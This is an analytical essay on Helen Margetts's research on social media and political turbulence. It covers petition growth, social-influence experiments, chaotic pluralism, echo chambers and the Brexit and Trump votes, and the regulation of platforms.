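# Helen Margetts on social media, platforms and instability in democratic politics

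## Tiny acts, unpredictable movements and chaotic pluralism

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes politics and government. In *Digitization and Democracy in a Crisis* (2020), a prize lecture for Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, she recalled that she started out in mathematics and worked for ten years as a programmer and systems analyst before taking up politics in 1990. According to LSE's profile, *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA*, she directed the Oxford Internet Institute from 2011 to 2018, then founded the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI, and ran it until 2025.

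Margetts's later arguments start from *Political Turbulence* (2015), which she wrote with the political scientist Peter John, the data scientist Scott Hale and the computational social scientist Taha Yasseri. They wanted to know why a few political causes on social media grow into mass movements within hours while nearly all the others fail. They concluded that large movements grow out of chain reactions among very small acts, and that these chain reactions are hard to forecast. They call the resulting politics "political turbulence".

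### From a tiny act to a movement

Political scientists often picture participation as a ladder, with signing a petition near the bottom, voting and going to meetings higher up, and armed struggle at the top. In *Rethinking Democracy with Social Media*, a chapter from 2019, Margetts argues that social media added new rungs below the lowest one, such as liking a post, following a politician or sharing an image. These tiny acts of political participation take almost no time or effort. Twenty years earlier, she writes, taking part meant joining a party or an organised group, sitting through meetings and knocking on doors, which few people outside an activist elite were willing to do.

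Critics dismissed the new acts as "slacktivism", and each does look trivial on its own, but Margetts is interested in how they affect other people. Someone who signed a paper petition in the street had little idea how many others had signed, whereas an online petition displays the count. Margetts and her co-authors call knowledge of what other people are doing social information. It affects whether people join, because effort spent on a hopeless cause is wasted. Each visible signature or like is a small signal that the cause might succeed. When some of the people who see it join, the count rises and the next viewers see a slightly stronger signal, but the chain ends if too few join.

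People also differ in how much encouragement they need to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defining a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would join a single participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference that a survey would be unlikely to detect, but participation would fall from 100 people to one.

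The example depends on people obeying their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) add noise to simulated people's decisions, so that someone might join slightly too early or too late. At one of their noise levels, a person with threshold 2 who sees one participant joins with a probability of about 45 per cent in each round, and the stalled chain soon starts again. In simulated groups of 1,000 with a fairly strong interest in acting, outcomes varied widely from group to group under exact thresholds, but with noise the variation vanished within ten rounds. Where too few people were willing to go first, noise sometimes set off a cascade that would otherwise never have begun. Noise can therefore make collective behaviour either easier or harder to predict, depending on the group.

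### What happened to 19,789 petitions

Failed movements rarely leave records, which makes it easy to overestimate how often online campaigns succeed. Petition sites are an exception because they also keep records of petitions that fail. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions on the UK government's site from August 2011 to February 2013. The petitions received 7.3 million signatures in total, but half of them had only one signature each. About 5 per cent reached 500, 0.7 per cent reached the 10,000 that earned an official response, and 0.1 per cent reached the 100,000 that qualified for a parliamentary debate.

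The successful ones were fast. A petition that stood at 100,000 after three months had needed, on average, 3,000 signatures in its first ten hours. Yasseri and his co-authors described the growth with a short equation:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ·r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is how strongly the particular petition attracts signatures, and r(t) is an "outreach factor" that applies to the whole site. If μ·r(t) is 0.5, 100 signatures bring in 50 more during the next hour. The outreach factor fell to 0.1 per cent within ten hours, and at that level even a popular petition barely grows. A petition's outcome was virtually settled after a day.

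The threshold model helps to explain why small differences can matter a great deal, but it does not describe well how these petitions grew. If people wait for others to sign, growth should be slow at first, speed up once a critical mass has joined, and then level off in an S-shaped curve. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow start, even in hourly data. They suggest that signing takes so little effort that plenty of people have thresholds low enough to sign straight away, and that the organiser's main problem is to reach them while the petition is still appearing in their feeds. About half of the site's users arrived from Facebook or Twitter.

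Margetts has given two different failure rates for petitions. In the essay *Of course social media is transforming politics* (December 2016), she wrote that 99.99 per cent of petitions to the UK or US governments miss 100,000 signatures. In the 2019 chapter, she wrote that 0.1 per cent of UK petitions and 0.7 per cent of US petitions reach that mark. For the UK, the essay's figure implies about two successes among 19,789 petitions, and the chapter's implies about twenty. The hourly data agree with the chapter, so the essay overstated the UK failure rate. This doesn't undermine her argument, since one in a thousand is still very few.

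Later figures for the UK are similarly lopsided. In *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), 64 per cent of roughly 11,000 petitions had fewer than 100 signatures, while the top ten received 30 per cent of the 31.5 million signatures. Some of the pattern comes from the site's rules, since petitions tended to lose momentum after passing its thresholds of 10,000 or 100,000 signatures, perhaps because organisers and signers felt they had already won.

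### Two experiments on social information

A few petitions may attract far more signatures than the rest because people copy one another, or because those petitions are much better. To find out which, researchers have to vary the information people see about what others are doing and observe what changes.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues did so with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and its choices served as a measure of each song's quality. Everyone else could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds" that started out the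 same and ran separately.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among the people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. In a second experiment the songs appeared in order of popularity instead of at random, and both effects grew. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

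The second experiment also moved popular songs to the top of the page, where people look first, so researchers have since tried to separate the effect of position from that of popularity. According to the review in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence, and another experiment modelled on the music study found no evidence that social influence had any effect. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that if a site ranks songs by quality, social influence helps the best ones win and the market becomes predictable. On that view, the way a site uses popularity data causes the instability, and a designer could remove much of it.

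Margetts and her co-authors tested the same idea on politics after the UK petition site's homepage began, in March 2012, to list the six petitions with the most signatures in the previous hour. In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) treated the change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare behaviour before and after. The officials who ran the site had expected the list to attract more signers without affecting which petitions they signed.

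The results were the opposite of what the team had expected. In the main analysis, total signatures fell from 11,846 a day to 7,308, though the site was losing its novelty in those months and the team does not blame the list. Signatures also became more concentrated on a few petitions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 when one petition gets them all, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. After allowing for how fast each petition was already growing, the team found that first place on the list brought between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than second, and third place slightly more than fourth. There was no clear difference between any other neighbouring places. The list had two columns, and the researchers suspect that readers skimmed down the left one.

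Hale and colleagues inferred that some visitors, whom they call "aimless petitioners", come to the site wanting to sign something but with no particular cause in mind. From visitor data they estimated that 40 per cent of sessions passed through the homepage, and that if all those users had followed the list, the Gini coefficient would have risen by 0.06. It rose by 0.07. They took the closeness of the two figures as a sign that nearly everyone who saw the list was influenced by it. But the actual rise exceeded what was supposed to be a maximum, and the estimate used traffic from a later period, so something else may also have raised the coefficient. The comparison of places on the list is better evidence, because it compares petitions within the same hour.

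The petition study is also evidence about concentration and only indirectly about unpredictability, because it followed one site through one course of events. The claim that trending lists make politics more turbulent therefore depends on the music experiment for its evidence of unpredictability, since the researchers there could run the same process eight times.

### Growth without leaders

Movements that grow this way often fade. Margetts argues in the 2019 chapter that bringing a million people onto the streets used to require parties, leaders and local branches, which then held the movement together, chose its demands and bargained on its behalf. Social media let a movement reach that size without them, so when it succeeds it has nobody to negotiate and no agreed next step. Its members may not share much of an identity either. She argues that people on social media act first and identify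 with others later, if at all, whereas in the older account they identify with a cause before acting for it.

Her main example is Egypt, where protesters brought about "a revolution of sorts" in 2011 that did not last. She notes exceptions such as Podemos in Spain and the Five Star Movement in Italy, which both became parties. The explanation is plausible, but the chapter bases it on cases. A proper test would compare movements of similar size with and without leaders.

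### Chaotic pluralism

Pluralism is the theory that power in a democracy is spread among many competing groups, none of which dominates permanently. Margetts called her own version "chaotic pluralism" as early as February 2014, in her Paul Hirst Memorial Lecture at Birkbeck, and in the 2016 essay she defined it by four properties. Diversity and heterogeneity come from the older theory and mean that there are many groups and they want different things. To these she added non-linearity and high interconnectivity. Non-linearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes, so one more share may do nothing or may set off a mass response. High interconnectivity means that people and groups constantly see and react to each other. She argued that together these properties make democracies much more disorganised, unstable and unpredictable than the early pluralists imagined.

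The early pluralists Margetts chiefly has in mind are the American political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who described fairly stable, organised interests that bargain with each other and with officials. In the abstract of a talk in Santa Barbara, she wrote that tiny acts give citizens new ways to exert the "continuous pressure" on states that early pluralists hoped for. But her model lacks the stability of theirs, because the pressure comes from crowds that may not exist a week later.

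Paul Hirst, the British theorist whom the Birkbeck lecture commemorates, proposed associative democracy as a plan for reform. People would voluntarily build new forms of solidarity from the bottom up, as openDemocracy's essay *dangers of illiberalism call for pluralist state* describes. The plan depends on lasting associations that people join and run, whereas Margetts uses chaotic pluralism to describe what she thinks has happened in politics without such associations.

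The closest idea to chaotic pluralism is the "accelerated pluralism" of Bruce Bimber, an American political scientist who argued in 1998 that the internet would let issue groups form and act faster. In her 2020 lecture, Margetts said that her model goes beyond his. Judging by her definition, the difference is that her model allows for a mass movement with no group behind it, whereas Bimber's politics still consists of groups, though quicker and looser ones.

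Chaotic pluralism does not make politics equal. In his openDemocracy review of the book, *'Political Turbulence'*, Stuart Weir listed three old objections to pluralism that still apply: the wealthy and well connected start ahead, the state decides whom it will deal with, and large groups struggle to keep acting together. He says Margetts and her co-authors accept all three.

### Random, or only hard to predict?

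"Chaotic" has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in everyday English, where it suggests that anything can happen. A mathematically chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts fail. The weather is the usual example, and better instruments let forecasters predict it somewhat further ahead.

Margetts has used the word in both senses. According to *Social Media and Collective Political Action* (2016), the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a keynote she gave in May 2016, she compared politics to the weather, which is turbulent but which computers can still forecast, and suggested that similar methods might work on social media data. In the 2020 lecture, she spoke of a "new randomness" in social movements and said that this had given the model its label. She also admitted that the team was "never really able to establish what determined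 that success".

That admission fits either meaning. Success may have had no cause that anyone could have found in advance, or it may have had causes that the data left out, such as who shared a petition first or what was in the news that morning. Each petition ran only once, so nobody can check which is true. The team's growth equation gives every petition a fixed pull, μ, which is a kind of determinant, but researchers can measure it only after signatures start to arrive.

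The music experiment is the better guide here. Its separate worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable listeners but produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues concluded that this unpredictability is "inherent to the process", so knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove it. It had limits, though, because the best songs seldom flopped. In the petition data, nobody could know before launch which petition would take off, but a day later anyone could make a good guess. The 2016 comparison with the weather fits this evidence better than the 2020 reference to randomness. How much luck is involved in a petition's success depends partly on how prominently the site displays what is popular.

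Margetts also applies the idea to much larger events. In the 2019 chapter she writes of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election that "perhaps it could have been different", because the small signals that built support for each might have fizzled out. The experiments are much weaker evidence for this claim, because a referendum happens once, after months of campaigning by parties, newspapers and broadcasters, and people vote without seeing a running count.

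## Did social media cause Brexit and Trump's victory?

In the title of an essay published in December 2016, six weeks after Trump's election, Margetts cleared social media of blame for both his victory and Brexit. In the text, she accepts that social media helped to bring about both results, but rejects one popular account of how, in which echo chambers fed people their own opinions until they turned away from the political mainstream.

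### The argument and its gaps

An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, and when an algorithm creates it, people often call it a filter bubble. Margetts makes four points about the two votes:

- Earlier insurgents persuaded people that outsiders could win. They included Podemos, Bernie Sanders and Jeremy Corbyn, the left-winger who became leader of Britain's Labour Party in 2015.
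- Waves of populism came long before social media, for example in the 1930s.
- People who use social media come across more news sources than people who don't.
- Echo chambers preach to the converted, whereas the Leave and Trump campaigns had to win over the undecided.

She concludes that echo chambers do not explain the results.

The point about outsiders is a rival explanation that gives social media a causal role. A week after the US election, Margetts wrote in a post included in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Don't Shoot the Messenger!* (2016) that disaffected Democrats in the rustbelt had seen on social media that others felt as they did and that Trump was viable. She offers no evidence that one insurgent's success made voters more hopeful about the next. In an August 2016 post, Margetts and her three co-authors on the book noted that prediction markets gave Brexit only a 15 per cent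 chance when the polls closed. Bettors are not typical voters, but they had watched the same run of insurgencies and still expected Leave to lose.

The history of populism shows that it can arise without social media, but social media could still contribute to it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles. Most of those on populism linked it to digital media use. The same was true of polarisation and distrust in institutions, and these links were stronger in established democracies. Only 24 of the articles had causal evidence, so many of the links may exist because discontented people spend more time online.

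### How closed are people's feeds?

Margetts based her claim that social media expose people to opposing views mainly on *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a 2015 paper in *Science* by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. The three worked for Facebook and studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. They classified news stories by the politics of the people who shared them, and called a story "cross-cutting" if it came from the other side. Cross-cutting stories made up 24 per cent of the serious news shared by liberals' friends and 35 per cent of that shared by conservatives' friends. If people had received news from random users instead, the figures would have been about 45 per cent for liberals and 40 per cent for conservatives.

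Margetts's essay swaps the two figures for random sharing, which hides how much the result differs between conservatives and liberals. Compared with what random strangers would have shared, conservatives' friends shared nearly as much cross-cutting news, while liberals' friends shared only about half as much.

These percentages describe what friends shared, before Facebook's algorithm ranked it and users decided what to open. Ranking then made liberals 8 per cent less likely to see cross-cutting stories than like-minded ones, and conservatives 5 per cent less likely. Liberals were also 6 per cent less likely to click on cross-cutting stories, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limit what they see more than the algorithm does, and Margetts repeated this. For liberals, though, the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than their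 own clicking.

Her other evidence is a survey of 50,000 news consumers in 26 countries. She reports that people who did not use social media came across significantly fewer online news sources than those who did. But more sources do not necessarily mean more varied views, since a person can read six outlets that all agree with each other. The research reviewed by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gives her some support. It tends to link digital media to more diverse news, though less clearly than it links them to political participation.

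However, like-minded sources supplied most of what Facebook users saw in 2020, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Both findings can be true, because users may see more opposing news than non-users and still see mostly their own side. Margetts compares social media with reading only the *Daily Mail* in the 1930s, which is an easy standard to beat. The evidence supports her view that feeds are not sealed, but not the stronger claim in her 2019 chapter that social media are "actually reducing polarisation", for which she cites a single study of Twitter.

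### Do echo chambers only preach to the converted?

The audience for fake news in 2016 fits her description. In the 2019 chapter, Margetts reports an estimate that one in four Americans visited a fake-news site in the weeks around the election. Almost six in ten visits came from the 10 per cent of people with the most conservative online news diets. Russian propaganda had a similar audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

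But messages that reach only people who already agree can still win an election if they get those people to vote. Margetts mentions in her own chapter that much of the Russian material aimed to make people who already agreed feel strongly enough to act. Talking with like-minded people can also change people's views. In a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues, described in *Opinion dynamics* (2025), people discussed immigration over Zoom in like-minded or mixed groups. Those in like-minded groups came away with more extreme opinions and more affective polarisation (hostility towards the other political side), while in mixed groups that hostility fell.

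A live conversation is a stronger influence than a news feed, however, and the largest experiments on feeds support Margetts's view. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), the team cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people. Their feeds became more varied and less uncivil, but none of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, changed detectably. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that showing people the newest posts first, instead of letting the algorithm choose, made no significant difference to polarisation over three months.

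These results support her doubts about echo chambers better than anything she could cite in 2016. They are weakened, however, because the studies altered the feeds of people who had already used the platforms for some time. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that algorithms also influence whom people follow, and that a few months with a different feed do not undo those choices.

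In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. They also started to follow more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions comparably to the left, and people kept following the accounts they had picked up. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. However, the people who had the algorithm switched on and those who had it switched off had chosen different feeds before the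 experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

The result also counts against Margetts's statement in November 2016 that social media are "relatively neutral" about content. X in 2023 differed from Twitter in 2016 and had a new owner, Elon Musk. But Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

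Neither switch on X affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. Exposure to hostile content did affect affective polarisation in an experiment that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. For a week in the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people. Some participants saw far fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American public feeling. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested re-ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit, also found a statistically significant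 effect on polarisation.

Cutting like-minded content had little effect on polarisation, while cutting hostile content had a small but measurable effect. Critics of social media may therefore be right that feeds can polarise people but wrong about why. These findings are consistent with Margetts's argument against the echo chamber explanation, but they do not show that social media as a whole is harmless.

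### From attitudes to votes

There is more direct evidence on votes for Trump than on polarisation alone. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2018) compared 2016 with elections back to 1996. Relative to earlier years, the Republican share of the vote was as high or higher among the groups least active online. One would expect the opposite if social media had been the main force behind Trump's victory.

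In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used a chance difference in where people adopted Twitter. Twitter promoted itself at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and places where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more Twitter users years later. Those places had not voted differently before Twitter existed. They estimated that 10 per cent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's 2016 vote share by 0.2 percentage points, mainly because independents and moderates switched to Hillary Clinton.

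This supports Margetts's conclusion about Trump, at least for Twitter, but it means that social media can sway the undecided. Researchers also disagree about which party social media helps. Fujiwara and colleagues mention an unpublished study by Rotesi, who used the transfers of basketball players with Twitter accounts and found that social media hurt the Democrats between 2008 and 2016. Facebook may also differ from Twitter. Gauthier and colleagues report that net votes for Trump fell when researchers had people deactivate Facebook before the 2020 election, although the effect missed the threshold those researchers had set in advance. None of these studies examined Brexit.

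Margetts's claim that both votes could have gone the other way is easier to believe of Trump than of Brexit. Trump's win depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, while Leave won by nearly 1.3 million. The claim is also hard to reconcile with her view that social media is "not to blame". If a few more or fewer signals of support could have changed the result, then the platforms that carried them helped to decide it, along with every other small influence. Her two positions are consistent only if "blame" means being the underlying cause. She does trace the new populism to other causes, namely discontent, inequality and feelings of exclusion.

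### The exception for advertising

Margetts thinks Facebook did reach undecided voters in one way, through paid advertising. She refers to "a barrage of evidence" that it worked. The evidence she gives is that the Conservatives spent ten times as much as Labour on Facebook ads before the 2015 UK election, that the Leave campaign concentrated on such ads, and that Facebook advertising "has been credited" with Trump's victory.

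Margetts's evidence shows that the winners bought advertisements. To show that the advertisements won votes, someone would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't. Margetts asked for hard evidence about echo chambers but accepted much weaker evidence about advertising. If she is right about the effect of advertising, Facebook contributed to both results, although she could reply that the campaigns that paid for the advertisements are responsible.

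Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the 2020 US election in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset for the last six weeks of the campaign. The other Facebook users saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

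In 2020, the presidential campaigns showed most of their Facebook ads to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46 per cent asked for donations and 26 per cent tried to persuade.

The 2016 votes may have been different. Allcott and colleagues note that ads could matter more earlier in a campaign or where opinions are less settled, and the Brexit referendum, which split both main parties, might be such a case. Their results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, but not smaller effects, and an earlier estimate for television was only about 6. Trump's margin was so thin that an effect too small for this experiment to detect could have changed the result. Margetts may be right about advertising, but the evidence she gave does not establish it.

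### The Remain movement as a test

In March 2019, with Britain days away from a possible exit without a deal, Margetts looked for a more hopeful side to social media in *Can social media save UK politics from Brexit?*, an essay for the Library of Congress. Leave had organisations behind it, including a disciplined group of Conservative MPs, the UK Independence Party and two experienced referendum campaigns. Remain had had little to hold it together for three years "apart from social media". Remain is therefore a good test of her theory that movements which grow online without ordinary organisation tend not to last.

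Two events encouraged Margetts. A petition to revoke Article 50, the legal step by which Britain was leaving, passed 5 million signatures within about four days. On 23 March a huge crowd marched through London behind the People's Vote, a campaign for a second referendum. She saw "green shoots" of a lasting movement and suggested that this "tribe" was larger than the membership of any British party. She added that it was too early to tell, and that a general election would be an enormous challenge for such a loose group.

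She put the march at between one and two million people and thought it was probably the largest protest in British history. Crowd scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University estimated roughly 300,000 to 400,000. That would make it much smaller than the 2003 march against the Iraq war, where police counted at least 750,000. Her comparison of petition signatures with party membership is also generous, because signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a party.

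The petition eventually passed 6 million signatures, and the government rejected it. The Independent Group, formed by MPs who had left Labour and the Conservatives, was polling at 18 per cent when Margetts wrote. Under the name Change UK, it took about 3 per cent of the vote in the European elections that May, which Nigel Farage's new Brexit Party won. In October the leaders of the People's Vote campaign fell out in public and many of the staff walked out. Boris Johnson's Conservatives won a majority of 80 seats in December, and Change UK lost its last seats and disbanded. The UK left the European Union on 31 January 2020.

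This fits her model much better than her hope. Millions of people performed a tiny act within days, and no organisation turned their support into power. The support had not disappeared. Parties that favoured another referendum won about half of the vote in December 2019, but they split it among themselves under an electoral system in which a divided vote loses seats. The People's Vote campaign fits the model less well, because it had leaders and their quarrel crippled it.

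The model's classification of cases is also inconsistent. In August 2016, Margetts and her co-authors presented Leave as a typical turbulent movement, with "an absence of leaders in any conventional sense", and compared it with the protests in Egypt and Brazil. By 2019 she was presenting Leave as the organised side. Both descriptions are partly true, but a theory that allows both can explain almost any outcome. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how organised a movement is before they know how it ends.

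Margetts still objects to the way people blame social media. In *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, an interview from 2025 or later, Anya Pearson asked her whether they were an easy scapegoat, for instance in *Adolescence*, a television drama about a boy accused of murder. Margetts replied that commentators had overlooked the drama's out-of-control school and slightly violent father. She recalled her mother, a social worker, telling her that when a child has been injured, society looks for somebody to blame, and "that's what a social worker is for". Margetts feels that society now blames social media instead of "people or failing institutions", and she worries that this leaves people thinking nothing can be done. The experiments on X suggest, though, that the companies that design feeds have made mistakes, even if they are also easy targets.

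## Platforms as institutions of democracy

If redesigning a feed can change how people feel about the other party, as the experiments on X suggest, then the companies that design feeds have a kind of political power. In her 2019 chapter, Margetts calls social media companies the "new institutions of democracy". She doesn't define "institution", but her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People increasingly decide whether to sign, protest or vote while they are using a platform.
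2. They decide partly on social information, such as how many others have joined.
3. The platform's design determines which social information they see.
4. Its design therefore affects which causes grow.

The trending list on the UK petition site is evidence for the last two steps, since it concentrated signatures on fewer petitions. Facebook makes similar design choices for billions of people. In 2018 it dropped its trending list and began to favour posts from friends and family over news.

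These steps describe a power but not what anyone should do about it. Margetts supplied the missing premise in her 2020 lecture for Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, where she defined democracy by two principles: citizens control political decisions, and they share that control equally. Companies that shape political participation but answer mainly to their owners fit neither principle well.

Margetts rejects the idea that platforms are neutral tools, though in 2016 she called them relatively neutral because "the numbers are what matter". The two views are partly compatible, since ranking posts by popularity need not favour any opinion but still determines which posts spread.

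She also doubts that the law should treat platforms as publishers, and reports that many people think Germany's 2017 attempt to do so is impossible to police. The German law was narrower than that, requiring large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, whereas a publisher chooses and is responsible for everything it prints.

Platforms are also commonly compared to public utilities, though the chapter does not discuss this comparison. Margetts's argument counts against it, because a water company supplies every house with the same water, while a feed differs from one user to the next. A rule that guaranteed everyone an account would not change how platforms rank the content in each feed.

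A harder objection is that newspapers also influence which causes grow, yet democracies mostly leave their owners alone. Margetts does not answer this directly, but her work suggests a reply: a newspaper shows readers what its editor thinks, while a platform also shows them what everyone else is doing, and very few companies control that information.

### Three control problems

In the lecture, Margetts lists three "control problems" that social media have brought into democracy. One is the randomness of movements' success. She says this makes accountability harder but doesn't explain why. Her definition of democracy suggests a reason. If luck decides which of two equally popular causes reaches a million people, their supporters do not have an equal say.

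Harmful acts can be tiny too. Passing on a false rumour or joining in abuse takes no more effort than signing a petition, and can spread through the same chain reaction. Fake accounts do further damage because they falsify the social information that other people rely on. In the 2019 chapter, Margetts cites an analysis of 9 million tweets from the 2016 US campaign, which traced a third of pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic to bots or highly automated accounts. She accepts that the effect of such accounts is much harder to establish than their number.

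The remaining problem is that a few companies act as gatekeepers. Fighting harmful acts can make this worse, because the more a company removes, the more it decides what people may say. Margetts acknowledges this difficulty in the published lecture, where she complains that the platforms did too little, too late about hate and disinformation, and adds that such decisions "should not be in their gift".

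### Five stages of grief

Many writers treat these problems as signs that democracy is dying. Margetts sorts their reactions into five stages, borrowed from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's account of how people face death:

- Denial: technology is a neutral tool and changes nothing important. Real politics means long meetings and knocking on doors in bad weather.
- Bargaining: the internet will set people free if governments leave it alone, as the activist John Perry Barlow declared in 1996.
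- Anger: social media are to blame for everything from extremism to Trump.
- Depression: nobody can tell truth from falsehood any more, and the companies will keep growing whatever anyone does.
- Acceptance: platforms are part of the "political weather", and political institutions have to catch up.

In *The Five Stages of Democratic Grief*, Margetts argues that the first four reactions make it harder for democracies to adapt. This is easy to see for three of them, since people in denial see nothing to regulate, libertarians oppose regulation and pessimists think it is hopeless. It is less obvious for anger, because people who blame the platforms usually want more regulation.

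The lecture gives a better reason to worry about anger: politicians can use it to escape blame. When schools closed in 2020, England's exam regulator calculated grades with a formula that included each school's past results, and strong pupils at weak schools lost out. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Margetts points out that the formula was fairly simple and did what ministers had asked for.

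The scheme mostly classifies critics, though, rather than answering them. Calling a view "anger" describes the people who hold it and leaves open whether they are right. A critic could just as easily call acceptance "resignation". Margetts answers the angry critics elsewhere in the chapter, with evidence on echo chambers and fake news. To the pessimists she says only that the companies' control is "very much less absolute than we tend to believe". The metaphor also fits her view badly, because a dying patient who reaches acceptance accepts death, whereas Margetts thinks democracy has a chronic illness it can live with.

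The political theorist David Runciman makes the strongest case against Margetts in *How Democracy Ends* (2018). In her summary, he argues that a new Leviathan has arrived, headed by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, and Runciman means that a corporation now has comparable power. He also argues that digital technology has strengthened authoritarian regimes.

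Margetts's solution is for political institutions to catch up. An objection that goes beyond her summary is that the platforms' power, which makes regulation necessary, may also prevent it. Politicians need the platforms to reach voters, and the companies can lobby against new laws or win over a friendly government.

Margetts replies that #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the school climate strikes look more like "democratic renewal" than crisis. These movements show that people can organise on a platform, but its owner might still be able to stop them. Her better reply is that the European Union's 2018 data protection law changed how companies behave. As evidence she mentions the hundreds of emails that everyone received about it. The emails show that companies took notice of the law, but not that they handled people's data differently.

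### What she would change

Margetts doesn't believe in a single fix. She wants companies to be more open about how their algorithms choose what people see, and relies on journalists and campaigners to keep pressure on them. She also wants election regulators with "real teeth" and enough technical skill to know what they can demand of platforms. She thinks their rules should apply all year because parties now campaign all year.

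Margetts thinks regulation has limits. In 2017 she thought Amber Rudd, then UK home secretary, was trying to ban encrypted services such as WhatsApp, on which only the sender and receiver can read a message. She objected that a ban would damage relations with the companies and drive criminals to places that are harder to watch.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, has had mixed early results. Sir Ian Cheshire, chair of the regulator Ofcom, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that X had changed its behaviour (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Two weeks later, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the relevant duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

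Margetts thinks US regulators badly underestimated the market when they let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to reverse both purchases, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that it had not proved that the company, now called Meta, still held a monopoly. Even a break-up would address only the gatekeeper problem, because smaller platforms could still rank posts by popularity and spread abuse.

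She would also involve the public. Volunteers could check facts and report false stories, much as volunteers built Wikipedia, and schools could teach children to judge news that doesn't carry a familiar newspaper's name. Volunteers now write corrections on X, and Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025. But Meta used it to replace professional fact-checkers, whereas Margetts had suggested volunteers as one measure among many. Royal Holloway's *Academic Access to Social Media Data* points out that Meta made this change just as generative AI was making false claims more sophisticated.

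### Who gets to study the platforms

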